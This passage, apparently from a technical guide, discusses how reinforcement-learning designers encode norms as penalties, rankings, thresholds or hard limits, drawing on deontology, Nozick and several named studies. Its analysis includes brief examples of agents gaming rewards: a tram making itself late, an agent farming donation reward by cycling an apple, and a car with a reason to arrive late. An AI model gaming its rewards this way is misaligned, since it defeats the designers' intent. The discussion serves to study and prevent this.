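How the agent learns the separate estimates matters even before any norm changes, as it does for a ranked learner. If each estimate assumed that the robot would then do whatever was best for that objective alone, Station Road would seem to offer both a delivery worth 10 and no breaches, and the robot would end up with 2 instead of 4. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that separate Q-learning leads to this kind of poor overall behaviour, while Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, leads to the best overall policy. Neufeld and colleagues choose each action by the combined score, and their suspension rule uses estimates for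 the combined policy. For those estimates to be right, each update must also assume that the next action comes from the combined policy.

Another weakness of the suspension rule is that it treats the norms now in force as permanent. If the city's permission to use the cycle lane ends at noon, a robot that enters at 11:59 does not anticipate the fines it will incur a minute later. Similarly, the merchant would not wait beside a tree at step 14 for a permission that starts at step 15. A designer who knows the timetable can add the time to the state during training, but this makes the environment larger.

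### What it costs

Computing the two fines in the first merchant test took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and needed less than 256 GB of memory. The other computations ran on a machine with 16 GB, and Neufeld and colleagues call finding the weights for those two tests fairly trivial. In the worst case, the number of policies on the hull is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, and each norm that requires memory multiplies the number of states.

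They describe this burden as heavy and say research should aim to reduce it. They also acknowledge that Q-learning with a table of estimates does not suit complex environments. Although the agent learns without a model of the environment, the designer still needs one to compute the fines.

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues returned to the merchant and searched for suitable fines by training agents with different values. They arrived at different fines but the same behaviour, so the fine doesn't have to be the exact minimum.

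They also used this kind of search in a version of Pac-Man that combines a dilemma with a contrary-to-duty obligation. Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, must not eat ghosts, and must stand still for a turn after eating one. The first norm has priority, but the search allowed small losses on it in return for large gains on the others. The best possible result is therefore one ghost and one pause per game. With the better of two learning algorithms, the agents ate an average of 1.10 ghosts per game, compared with 3.64 for agents trained without norms. They missed the deadline for eating a ghost in 3.3% of games and skipped the required pause about three times in 1,000.

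## Decide what may be traded off and what may not

The search for fines in the last Pac-Man test allowed a small loss on the top-ranked norm in exchange for large gains on the others. Whether a designer should accept such trades depends on whether keeping the norm is one good among several, which enough of another good can outweigh, or a limit on what the agent may do in pursuit of any good. These two views come from an old dispute in moral philosophy and call for different reward functions.

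### Outcomes and duties

Consequentialists first decide which states of affairs are good and then call a choice right if it produces the most good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains. Utilitarians count only welfare as good, while other consequentialists count several goods, which can include a fair distribution or even the keeping of duties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues classify their framework of weighted values as consequentialist, and specifically as welfarist utilitarian.

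Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however much good they do. The usual example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If killing the healthy patient had no further effects, a consequentialist would have to recommend it, and a deontologist would forbid it. The duty is also personal, in that each surgeon must not kill, even to reduce the total number of killings.

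Some consequentialists try to reach the deontologist's verdicts by judging rules instead of single acts. They recommend following the rules that have the best results overall, much as designers justify a norm of yielding at crossings by its effect on safety. Critics answer with cases where breaking the rule does more good. For example, a delivery robot does no good by yielding to a man who has already waved it on. If the rule matters only for its results, the robot has no reason to yield here, so anyone who thinks it should yield must think the rule matters for some other reason.

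A welfarist designer needs a score for each value and a weight for each score, and a reward function can easily provide both. But a deontic designer needs to exclude some actions from the comparison altogether. An ordinary reward function can't do that, because it gives every action a number and only gives forbidden actions lower ones.

### Weights are exchange rates

If a reward function gives weight w₁ to one value and w₂ to another, losing one unit of the first lowers the reward as much as losing w₁/w₂ units of the second. In the crowded street, the robot queued, as its designers wanted, with weights of 3.15 on safety, 1.1 on comfort and 1 on delivery. Under those weights, a gain of 3.15 units of delivery, or of 3.15/1.1 = 2.86 units of comfort, offsets the loss of one unit of safety.

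Driving in the road loses 2 units of safety, which counts as much as losing 6.3 units of delivery. It earns 10 units of delivery and queueing earns 4, so driving in the road gains only 6, and the robot queues. If the shop adds a bonus of 1 for fast deliveries, the gain rises to 7 and the robot drives in the road. The designers ranked safety first, but the robot follows that ranking only while the gain in delivery stays below 6.3.

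The same weights determine how much risk a convenience can justify. If injuring someone scores −10 on safety, it lowers the weighted sum by 31.5, and an extra probability p of injury lowers the expected sum by 31.5p. A gain of 1 on delivery therefore offsets up to 1/31.5, or about 3.2 percentage points, of extra risk.

A welfarist would find that rate appalling but wouldn't object to having a rate. People accept small risks to others whenever they drive to the shops, and a designer who writes the rate down can show it to the people who bear the risk. That is an advantage over a rule of thumb whose implied rate nobody has worked out. A deontologist would object that some losses should have no rate at all, and a strict ranking looks like the obvious way to respect that.

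### A strict ranking when outcomes are uncertain

A strict ranking causes trouble because almost every action carries some risk, so the options in almost every choice differ at least slightly on the top value. Suppose the robot carries insulin, and its designers rank pedestrians' safety first and patients' health second.

| Route | Pedestrians injured per million trips | Doses missed per million trips |
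|---|---|---|
| High Street | 100 | 10,000 |
| Mill Lane | 99 | 900,000 |

If an injury scores −1, the expected return on safety is −0.000100 on the High Street and −0.000099 on Mill Lane. Safety is the top value, so the ranking selects Mill Lane, even though this means 890,000 more missed doses for each injury avoided. A weighted sum would select Mill Lane only if one injury counted for more than 890,000 missed doses. A learner with a tolerance would probably treat the two routes as tied and take the High Street, but then the tolerance determines the moral decision.

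One response is to count missed doses as a loss of safety too. The designer then has to say how many missed doses equal one injury, which brings back an exchange rate, now within one entry of the reward vector instead of between entries. Every entry already works like this, because it adds up harms to different people at different times. If a bruise scores −1 and a broken leg −10, a robot that puts safety above everything will break one leg to prevent eleven bruises. A value ranked first is therefore still a good to promote rather than a duty, and nothing limits how far the agent will go to promote it.

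Deontologists have trouble with risk as well. The Encyclopedia asks whether you may take a scenic drive if traffic slightly raises the chance that you miss a lunch you promised to attend. If any chance of a breach counted as a breach, a promise would forbid every trip that might make you break it. Some deontologists avoid this by forbidding people to intend harm while allowing good results to justify a risk of it. On that view, neither of the robot's routes breaks a duty, so the robot can choose between them by comparing missed doses, which favours the High Street.

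Violation specifications can't capture that distinction by themselves. The label "bump" applies whether the robot drove at a pedestrian or the pedestrian stepped out in front of it. A designer can forbid the conduct instead of the result, for example with a rule against exceeding walking pace near people. The robot can always follow that rule, but it can't be certain of never bumping into anyone once it leaves its depot.

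### Thresholds and where to put them

Thresholds are a compromise. If the designers decide that up to 100 injuries per million trips is safe enough, both routes pass and the robot takes the High Street. Deontologists use similar thresholds for duties. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a threshold constraint as one that forbids a kind of act only up to a certain point. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand.

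The standard objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Why should torture be justified to save 1,000 lives, rather than 900 or 2,000? A threshold also produces strange results just below the line. If 999 people are in danger and the threshold is 1,000, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger, because torture would then be permissible to save them all.

This puzzle is also a practical problem for a learning agent. Suppose the robot is allowed to use the cycle lane only when it carries at least five urgent doses. With four, it may learn to wait for a fifth, as the tram learned to make itself late. A threshold on risk has a different weakness. Once a route causes no more than 100 injuries per million trips, the robot gains nothing by reducing the number to 50, so it will not accept even a minute's delay to do so.

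Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, acknowledge that setting a probability threshold at 0.5 rather than 0.51 may seem arbitrary. They reply that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of a system's components and a wider case for what is acceptable where the system will operate. Engineers can therefore give a reason for the number, but choosing it still requires a moral judgement, because component failure rates don't determine how many injuries are acceptable.

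In a sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a baby takes more to justify than stepping on a snail. The Encyclopedia, crediting Amartya Sen, says this version can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent itself does. For example, suppose a breach of seriousness k is permissible only if it prevents more than c × k of harm. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each unit of harm it prevents, and a penalty of c × k for the breach, will commit the breach in exactly the same cases.

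So a fine already works as a threshold, but profit alone can cross it. A threshold deontologist would usually break a norm only to prevent a disaster, while the merchant with a fine of 110 for cutting wood would cut it for any profit above 110. A designer who wants the stricter version has to leave the agent's own goal out of the comparison, for instance by letting only the prevention of serious harm cancel a fine.

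### One breach now or two later

A large enough penalty for breaking a norm, or ranking the norm above everything else, stops an agent from breaking it to gain other rewards. To test whether such an agent is dutiful, suppose the robot's brakes fail on a slope. If it steers into a man beside it, the collision stops it. Otherwise, it rolls on and hits two people. The norm is never to bump into anyone, each person hit counts as one breach, and the discount factor is 0.9.

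| What the robot does | When it hits people | Discounted breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Steers into the man | One now | 1 |
| Rolls on, short slope | Two at the next step | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Rolls on, long slope | Two after ten steps | 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 |

On the short slope, an agent that minimises breaches steers into the man. A higher fine doesn't change this, because it multiplies the penalties for both options equally. With a fine of 1,000, the agent compares 1,000 with 1,800. Ranking the norm first doesn't change it either, because the agent still only tries to do as well as possible on that norm. On the long slope, discounting reverses the choice and the agent spares the man. A deontologist may approve of that choice but not of the reason for it, since without discounting the agent would steer into the man on either slope.

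Many deontologists would also distinguish two ways of hitting the man. In the best-known pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people think it permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one worker, but wrong to push a heavy man in front of it to stop it. On one common explanation, pushing the man is wrong because it uses his body as the means of saving the five, whereas diverting the trolley would save them even if nobody were on the side track. The robot that steers into the man uses him as a brake, but if it turned into a side street where one man happened to be standing, it would be diverting the danger. The reward function gives 1 against 1.8 in both cases.

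In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) calls the moral version of this structure a "utilitarianism of rights". It aims to minimise rights violations, so it would require someone to violate a right whenever that reduced the total. In his example, a mob is killing and burning its way through a town, and a utilitarian of rights would have to punish an innocent man if that would calm the mob. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations.

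The robot's reward function counts only the robot's own breaches, so it is not quite a utilitarianism of rights. The robot would not bump into one person to stop two other robots from bumping into four. Nozick considers this variation in a footnote, where someone gives infinite negative weight to "my" violating a right, so that no number of violations by other people could outweigh it. That weight stops an agent from trading its own violation against other people's, but the robot on the slope trades its own breach now against its own breaches later. The weight would have to attach to "my breaching the norm now" to block that trade as well.

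A ranked learner that keeps a separate estimate for each norm can approximate this. If the designer sets the discount factor to 0 for the norm and leaves it at 0.9 for the robot's own goal, the norm's estimate covers only the present step. Steering into the man scores −1 and rolling on scores 0, so the robot rolls on. But the same setting fails for duties with deadlines. If the robot has to deliver medicine before noon, a breach occurs only at noon, so the norm's estimate gives the robot no reason to set out at nine.

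### Can duties be restated as outcomes?

The footnote's trick raises the possibility that duties and outcomes differ only in how they are written down, since a clever enough goal might reproduce what a dutiful agent does. In an earlier paper, *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, Nozick allowed that one may always be able to produce a "gimmicky" function whose maximisation mirrors a person's moral views in some area. Skalse and Abate's construction is such a function, giving −1 to every action except the one that a known policy would take.

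Sileno and Zurek (2026) point out in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* that constraints can be translated into quantities to optimise, and vice versa. A designer can recast a set of constraints as a total of violations to minimise. An agent that maximises good outcomes can be described as obeying a strict rule always to take the best action, or a looser rule never to take an action that scores below some minimum. Sileno and Zurek call this second translation lossy and don't think such reformulations make the two forms interchangeable in practice.

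Nozick would exclude the gimmicks from what counts as a goal-based view. One reason to agree is that they don't explain which actions are permissible, since someone has to know that before writing the function. He also mentions a mathematical technique that replaces a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones, each with a penalty for breaking the constraint. Such penalties can fail to enforce the constraint, as when a heavier safety weight made the robot slow down near pedestrians but never made it stop.

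Makarova and Abbas face a related difficulty from the other direction. Their logic derives duties from utility: an agent ought to bring about whatever is true under its best actions. A norm therefore implies a second, hidden reward function beside the one for the agent's task. But they suspect that some of the norms they want can't be captured by an ordinary reward summed over steps. Someone would then have to decide which whole histories deserve a high utility, and would naturally state that decision as a logical formula, even though the utility was supposed to explain such formulas. They call this a circularity, because "best" is defined by highest utility and utility is then defined by what is "best".

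Even if the translation always worked, we would still face the moral question of whether an agent should minimise breaches or refuse to commit them, since the two policies lead to different choices on the slope. The argument for minimising is that if a breach is bad, two are worse than one, so an agent that refuses to commit one breach that would prevent two others makes the world worse by the norm's own standard. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, and some also apply it to cases where the breaches prevented would be the agent's own future ones rather than other people's.

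Nozick's reply appeals to the separateness of persons. You might accept an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, because the pain and the relief are both yours. But when society sacrifices one person for others, no larger being experiences both the loss and the gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian need not believe in any such being. They can hold that it is rational to reduce total costs wherever they fall, and that the dentist visit is a case where they all fall on one person. To resist this, Nozick has to insist that balancing costs makes sense only within a single life. Even that would show only that nobody is obliged to make sacrifices for others, and he would need a further argument to show that imposing them is wrong.

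The separateness argument also depends on the victims being different people. If the robot must either bump into a woman once now or bump into her twice a moment later, the loss and the gain are both hers, so the argument gives little reason against steering into her now. The reward vector doesn't record who suffers a breach, so it treats this case like the one with three different people.

Another reply to the paradox is that wrongs to different people can't add up to anything worse. But if harms don't add up either, five deaths are no worse than one, and there is no reason to divert the trolley from the five workers to the one. A robot that cannot avoid some breach would likewise have no reason to prefer one collision to ten. Few deontologists accept that. Most want numbers to matter in some situations but not to justify the killing in the surgeon's hospital, and according to the Encyclopedia,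 how to explain this is an unsolved problem.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a different solution, which suits a designer better. On his account, a norm gives a reason to comply and also excludes other considerations that would normally count. The surgeon therefore does not weigh the good that the organs could do against the duty. A penalty can give an agent a reason to comply, but excluding the other considerations requires removing the action from the agent's options.

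### Good, bad, right and wrong

Knoks and Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion from the form of the reward. Because a reward comes in degrees, they let it represent an amount of good or bad, or a reason, but not rightness. The table shows where each kind of term applies.

| Part of the learning system | Good or bad | A reason for or against | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for an action in a state | Yes | Yes | No |
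| Action in a state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy | Yes | No | Yes |

An action counts as right when it belongs to the best policy, so an action with a negative reward can still be right, just as an unpleasant visit to the dentist can be part of the best plan. Waiting at the crossing delays the robot, but if the moral reward makes waiting part of the best policy, the robot ought to wait.

A single reward represents neither values nor reasons well. Smoking a cigarette is good for you in one respect, because you enjoy it, and bad in another, because it harms your health, and one number can't represent both. Similarly, if you break a dinner promise to save a drowning child, the promise remains a reason, which explains why you still owe your friend an apology. If saving the child counts for, say, 10 and breaking the promise for −2, a single reward of 8 doesn't show that a promise was broken. A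 reward vector keeps the two numbers separate.

They also examine an older example in which a reward function is supposed to represent ethics itself. David Abel and colleagues imagined an agent that doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, but can ask before acting. Baking earns 1 in the state where baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 in the state where killing is ethical. Asking first has the highest expected reward, and Abel and colleagues consider this policy sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik note that it implies killing three people is the right thing to do in the second state. The reward function has an ordinary form, even though the example may be a joke. Whatever numbers the designer chooses, some action comes out best, and nothing in the form of the reward rules any action out.

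Their account of rightness conflicts with their own list of differences between the two kinds of category, which says that good and bad depend on the available alternatives but right and wrong do not. They count an action as right if it belongs to the best policy, and which policy is best does depend on the alternatives. If the robot can only hit a pushchair fast or hit it slowly, hitting it slowly belongs to the best policy and so counts as right. Removing an option from the environment can therefore make a wrong action right without changing what it does to anyone. A list of forbidden actions avoids this problem, because hitting a pushchair stays on the list however few options are left.

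### Norms as limits, values inside them

Sileno and Zurek propose using two different mechanisms for the two kinds of requirement. Norms mark out an acceptable region AR, which contains the combinations of state and action that the agent may choose. Values then decide between the choices inside it. In state s the agent takes the action a that achieves

max v(s, a) subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

where v scores how well the action serves the values, after some rule has combined them into one number. That rule may be a weighted sum, but Sileno and Zurek don't insist on one. If AR contains everything, the agent is a pure consequentialist. If v is 0 everywhere, any compliant action will do, and the agent is purely deontic.

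In a learning system, v can be the expected return, computed assuming that the agent will also keep to acceptable actions later. The designer removes the forbidden actions and trains an ordinary learner on the rest. HAVA's filter for legal and safety norms works this way. In the crowded street example, a robot that may not drive in the road chooses between queueing and squeezing past, regardless of whether driving there would earn 10, 11 or 1,000.

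Unlike a weight, such a limit stays valid when a new shortcut or a delivery bonus changes what the actions earn. It is also easier to check. Sileno and Zurek distinguish requirements on conduct, which an observer can assess while the agent is acting, from requirements on consequences, which may appear late and have several causes. Anyone can see whether the robot is in the road, but it may take thousands of trips to establish whether its route was the safest one.

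However, the region may exclude very good actions. A robot that may never enter the cycle lane will block an ambulance instead of moving aside, unless someone thought to write an exception. Sileno and Zurek therefore want people to keep assessing the norms against the values they are meant to serve. They sketch a test in which a person sets a minimum for each value. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets every minimum, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. The last category seems too generous, because it includes obligations that meet the minimum for comfort but not for safety. A designer could at least make the minimum for safety compulsory.

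The paper is a conceptual sketch with no experiments, and it leaves open how to handle duties that unfold over time. A limit on single actions works well for "never drive in the road" but badly for "deliver the medicine before noon". At ten o'clock a short wait breaks no rule, and neither does the next one, but enough short waits will miss the deadline. For such duties the designer has to limit whole policies.

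### Improving a policy within a limit

Makarova and Abbas keep the task in the reward function and put norms about probabilities in a separate formula, because they think that balancing such norms through rewards has many pitfalls. Their example is a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing three tasks quickly: a reminder about medication, help with the shower, and breakfast. Its norms might require that breakfast usually follow the shower, and that medication follow breakfast except on fasting days.

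They state the norms in Expected Act Utilitarianism, a logic about what an agent sees to. In this logic, an agent ought to see to whatever holds under the actions with the highest expected utility. The content of each duty is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic, which describes how likely certain runs are. The basic form is

P≥λ(Φ U Ψ)

The constraint requires the agent to have a probability of at least λ of reaching a state where Ψ holds, with Φ holding at every step before that. If Φ is "no hazard", Ψ is "at the goal" and λ = 0.85, the agent must have at least an 85% chance of reaching the goal without passing through a hazard. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy the constraint from the starting state.

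The algorithm needs a model of the environment and works through the states one at a time:

1. Find a first policy that satisfies the formula, using the highest probability any policy can achieve.
2. Compute the probability of success from each state under the current policy.
3. For the state under review, compute the probability of success if the agent takes each possible action once and then follows the current policy. Keep the actions that reach at least λ.
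4. Among these, switch to the action with the highest expected return if it improves on the current one.
5. Continue until a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that this ends in a local optimum, where changing the policy in any single state either fails to improve it or breaks the requirement. In two small environments, they checked every policy to find the best one and compared their results with it.

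| Environment | Requirement from the start | Return found | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | At least 0.4 chance of reaching the target | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states | At least 0.56 chance of reaching the target without passing through a certain state | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six states | At least 0.3 chance of reaching the target | 26.03 | 78.71 |
| Six states | At least 0.85 chance of reaching the goal without a hazard | A local optimum | 168.42 |

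In the third test, the algorithm got stuck on a policy that earned a third of what was possible. Reaching the best policy requires changing the actions in two states at once, and the algorithm changes only one at a time. Occasional random choices among the acceptable actions help it escape. In the fourth test, choosing at random 40% of the time worked best, but even then only 42 of 100 runs reached the best policy, a weak result for a problem with six states, where checking every policy is still easy.

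The proof also assumes that step 3 keeps every policy within the requirement, but this can fail. Suppose the robot must have at least a 0.8 chance of reaching a clinic. From the depot, it reaches a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down. From the junction, a careful route always succeeds, and a faster one succeeds with probability 0.8. The faster route just meets the 0.8 threshold when tested at the junction, but it lowers the chance of success from the depot from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which breaks the requirement. A designer can fix this by checking the probability from the starting state before accepting any change.

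Even a correct version would be less absolute than the word "constraint" suggests. A policy with a 15% chance of failure fully satisfies the fourth requirement, and the agent gets no credit for reducing that chance to 5%. The limit is hard, but it applies to the probability of failure, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

### When no action is permitted

Limits can also leave the agent with no permitted action. On the slope, the robot that refuses to steer into the man rolls on, and a moment later every option involves hitting someone. For Sileno and Zurek, an empty acceptable region means that the norms contain an unresolved conflict. They add a function that takes the norms, values and present state as input and produces overriding rules until at least one action becomes acceptable. For example, it might relax a norm only when doing so prevents more than a certain amount of harm.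 They don't specify a procedure, but they insist that doing nothing is also a decision.

Some empty regions result from how the designer treats actions that the norms don't mention. A permissive default accepts any action the norms don't forbid, while a restrictive default accepts only actions that some norm permits or requires. Under a restrictive default, a robot in a situation nobody foresaw may have no acceptable action even though no norms conflict.

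Makarova and Abbas, who set aside conflicts between norms, instead allow every action in a state from which the agent has no chance of meeting the requirement, reasoning that none can make a difference. This is reasonable when the requirement is to reach a target, but dangerous as a general treatment of norms. Once the robot on the slope is certain to hit somebody, the norm would no longer affect its choice, and it might hit two people instead of one because that route is quicker. The algorithm also has no rule for choosing an action when the best remaining chance of meeting the requirement is above zero but below λ, since no action then passes the test.

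The objection to counting breaches is much weaker when every option is a breach. Deontologists object to an agent committing a breach it could avoid in order to lower the total. When the agent can't avoid a breach, most deontologists would rather have fewer victims than more. So a designer can combine the two approaches by removing forbidden actions while any other action is available, and using the Vienna group's ranked count of breaches when none is.

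Philosophers have two main ways of dealing with conflicting duties, and both have counterparts in the norms a designer writes. One builds the exceptions into the duty, so that "don't enter the cycle lane" really means "don't enter it unless an ambulance needs the road". The other, from W. D. Ross, treats each duty as binding unless another overrides it. On some readings, an overridden duty creates a new one, such as a duty to apologise or compensate. A contrary-to-duty norm that requires the robot to report a collision plays the same role. The Encyclopedia warns that if good outcomes can override duties, as other duties can, the theory risks turning into consequentialism.

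It would be better still to keep the robot out of such traps by also forbidding actions that lead to a state with no permitted action. But if the designer forbids every action that has any chance of leading to such a state, the robot will never leave its depot, because brakes can fail on any journey. So even a designer who wanted no risk threshold has to set one.

The table matches common requirements to the mechanism that seems to suit each best.

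| Kind of requirement | Example | Mechanism | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss that other goods can make up for | A few minutes' inconvenience to bystanders | Penalty | The exchange rate it implies, including under risk |
| A duty that allows the agent to compensate instead | On-time delivery, with a refund if late | Penalty equal to the compensation | Gains that make frequent lateness profitable |
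| A clear priority between goods that rarely conflict | Comfort before speed | Rank | Tiny gains in the higher value that cost a lot below it |
| A risk that no useful agent can reduce to zero | Injuries per million trips | Threshold | No incentive to do better than the threshold |
| A duty with a deadline | Medicine before noon | Threshold on the probability that the whole policy complies | Who chose the probability, and why |
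| Conduct that the agent can always avoid | Exceeding walking pace near people | Hard limit | Good actions that the limit excludes |
| A rule that should yield only in an emergency | Staying out of the cycle lane | Hard limit with a threshold for overriding it | An agent that brings about the emergency |
| Duties that the agent can no longer keep together | Avoiding everyone after the brakes fail | Rank the norms and minimise breaches | Using this count while a permitted action remains |

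## Train larger systems and several agents, and test the result

The exact method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues works for one agent with a complete model of its surroundings and few enough states to list. A delivery robot on a real street, however, shares the pavement with other firms' robots, sees only part of the street, and will meet situations that no model includes. The Barcelona group has extended the method to several agents and then to larger environments. Each extension needs further assumptions or gives up part of the proof, so the designer has to test the trained agents.

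### Several agents, one weight

When several agents learn together, each agent's expected return depends on what the others do. A set of policies, one for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. A policy is dominant if it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. An agent with a dominant policy can learn it without predicting the other agents' behaviour.

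Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, define an ethical equilibrium as a set of policies in which every agent does as well as it can at both avoiding breaches and earning praise, given what the others do. In a best-ethical equilibrium, each agent also does as well as it can on its own goal without doing worse on either of these. As in the single-agent method, the designer looks for a weight on the ethical reward, but here the weight must make these policies dominant.

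All agents get the same weight, because the group considers it unfair to pay some agents more than others for behaving well. The computation breaks down into single-agent problems:

1. Fix the policies of all agents but one, for example by having them stand still. Compute the remaining agent's best policy with the ethical reward ranked above its own goal. Do this for every agent. Together, the resulting policies are the target.
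2. Fix all agents but one at their target policies and compute the weight that the remaining agent needs. Do this for every agent.
3. Use the largest of these weights.

Step 1 finds the right target only if each agent's ethical policy is best whatever the others do. Suppose two robots can clear a fallen barrier only by pushing together, and earn praise only if they succeed. If one stands still, the other gains nothing by pushing, so step 1 produces a target in which neither robot pushes. Step 2 assumes that an agent needs the largest weight when all the others already behave ethically. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind tasks that some agents can complete for everyone, as when one passer-by is enough to save a drowning child. They left for future work a way to test whether an environment has an equilibrium in which each agent's ethical policy is best whatever the others do.

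### Apples and a donation box

Their test is a small version of the apple game, with two agents on a grid of 12 squares. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, and when both step onto the same apple, the more efficient one gets it. The reward for an agent's own goal adds 1 for each apple it gathers, and subtracts 1 for each apple it donates and for each step it spends with fewer than 10. The ethical reward adds 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and subtracts 1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough.

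When the box had room for five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the efficient one needed 1.6, so both trained with 2.6. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 400 steps. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and ranges from 0, when both agents hold the same number of apples, to 1, when one agent holds them all.

| Room in the box | Ethical weight | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, efficient agent | Both survive | Gini coefficient |
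|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 100% | 0.08 |

With ethical rewards, the efficient agent first gathered enough apples for itself and then donated, while the less efficient agent took apples from the box until it had enough too. The fall in inequality is less impressive than the survival rate. The less efficient agent ended up with fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest one, and holdings became more equal largely because about 15 apples lay unused in the box. The ethical reward function rewards donations whether or not anyone needs them.

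Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that the size of the donation reward doesn't matter, and that 2.34 would lead to the same behaviour as 0.7 because their process adjusts the weight. The rules of the game suggest otherwise. An agent with enough apples can take one from a full box and put it back at the next step. With their discount factor of 0.8, this earns an ethical return of

−1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44

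but with a donation reward of 2.34 it earns

−1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87

so the agent could keep collecting ethical reward by moving one apple back and forth. As in the single-agent version, the proof assumes that one policy can do best on both fines and praise. When the box is full, no policy can.

The group also trained the agents with a ranked learner instead of a weighted sum. When the group ranked the ethical reward first, both agents survived, but the efficient one ended up with about five fewer apples. When it ranked the agents' own goals first, only the efficient agent survived. Trainers can't reverse the order this way with a weighted sum.

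### Replace exact computation with neural networks

Even this small game was too large to solve in full. Counting the apples exactly gives more than five million states, so the group recorded only rough levels, such as "none", "too few", "enough" and "surplus", which left 18,432 states. Computing the weight then took an hour for each box, and training took a day. The original game has 512 squares. If its agents also see only their surroundings, they can't tell which state they are in, so the exact method can't be used.

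Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks on larger versions of the game, in which each agent sees an area of 9 by 9 squares and needs 15 apples. They find the weight by training several times:

1. Train the agents with an ethical weight of 10, which ought to be large enough to put ethics first. The result is the reference policy.
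2. Train them again with a weight of 0, which produces selfish agents. For each agent, compute the weight at which the reference policy would score as much as the selfish one, and take the largest.
3. Add a small margin and train with that weight. If the returns match the reference, stop. Otherwise, put the new policies in place of the selfish ones and compute the weight again.

The weight in step 2 is again the gain on the agent's own goal divided by the loss on the ethical reward. One efficient agent in the larger game had returns of −125.33 on its own goal and −0.28 on ethics when selfish, and −164.65 and 15.33 under the reference policy. This gives

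(−125.33 + 164.65) / (15.33 + 0.28) = 2.52

and the group used 2.6.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 256 | 512 |
| Efficient agents | 1 | 2 |
| Ethical weight | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Everyone survives without ethical rewards | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Everyone survives with them | 100% | 100% |
| Box full at the end | 100% | 95% |

In 1,000 test runs of 500 steps for each version, no agent took an apple it wasn't entitled to. The smaller weight also interfered less with the agents' own goals than the weight of 10 did. The efficient agent's return on its own goal rose from −164.65 to −138.02, and its ethical return barely changed.

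When its conditions hold, the exact process guarantees that ethical behaviour is dominant for every agent. The approximate process loses that guarantee. It is meant to produce an environment with at least one near-equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε, on ethics or on its own goal, by changing its policy alone. Mayoral Macau and colleagues don't report a figure for ε, and other, less ethical equilibria may also exist. The reference policy also depends on a guessed weight and a learner that may stop short of the best policy.

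In their 2025 paper on the apple game, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replaced the guessed weight with a ranked learner, a multi-agent version of the policy-gradient method from Skalse and colleagues. This let them compute a reference policy for a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. But the repeated training needed to find the weight took about six-sevenths of the total computation, according to *Safety embedding*, a 2025 report on work in progress by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

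*Safety embedding* proposes skipping the search and keeping the final weights that the ranked learner reaches during training. This would save a lot of computation. However, the learner lowers its weight on safety whenever safety recovers, so the final weight may be only just large enough.

The group's test environment is a driving simulator where a car controls its steering and speed continuously. Its safety reward gives up to 0.625 per step for staying in the middle of the right-hand lane. If arriving ends the run, a car that puts this reward strictly first has a reason to arrive late, as the merchant did when it was rewarded for compliance. A penalty for driving below 20 km/h limits the delay.

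Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, expects any agent trained in a well-designed environment to be aligned. The theorem guarantees this only for learners that find the best policy. Neural networks often don't find it, so the trained agent needs to be tested separately.

### Measure each objective separately

A high combined reward doesn't show that the ranking holds. With the weights computed earlier, a robot in the crowded street that queues as it should but delivers a little late can score 3.7, the same as one that squeezes past pedestrians or drives in the road. The tester therefore needs to measure the return on each value and count the breaches of each norm, over several training runs with different random seeds.

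The count of violations must also be complete. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) test every agent in a copy of its environment that counts all violations without penalizing the agent or ending the run. Their environment is the survival game Craftax. The game's own records include only the first killing of each type of creature, so they would make the most violent agents look much better than they are.

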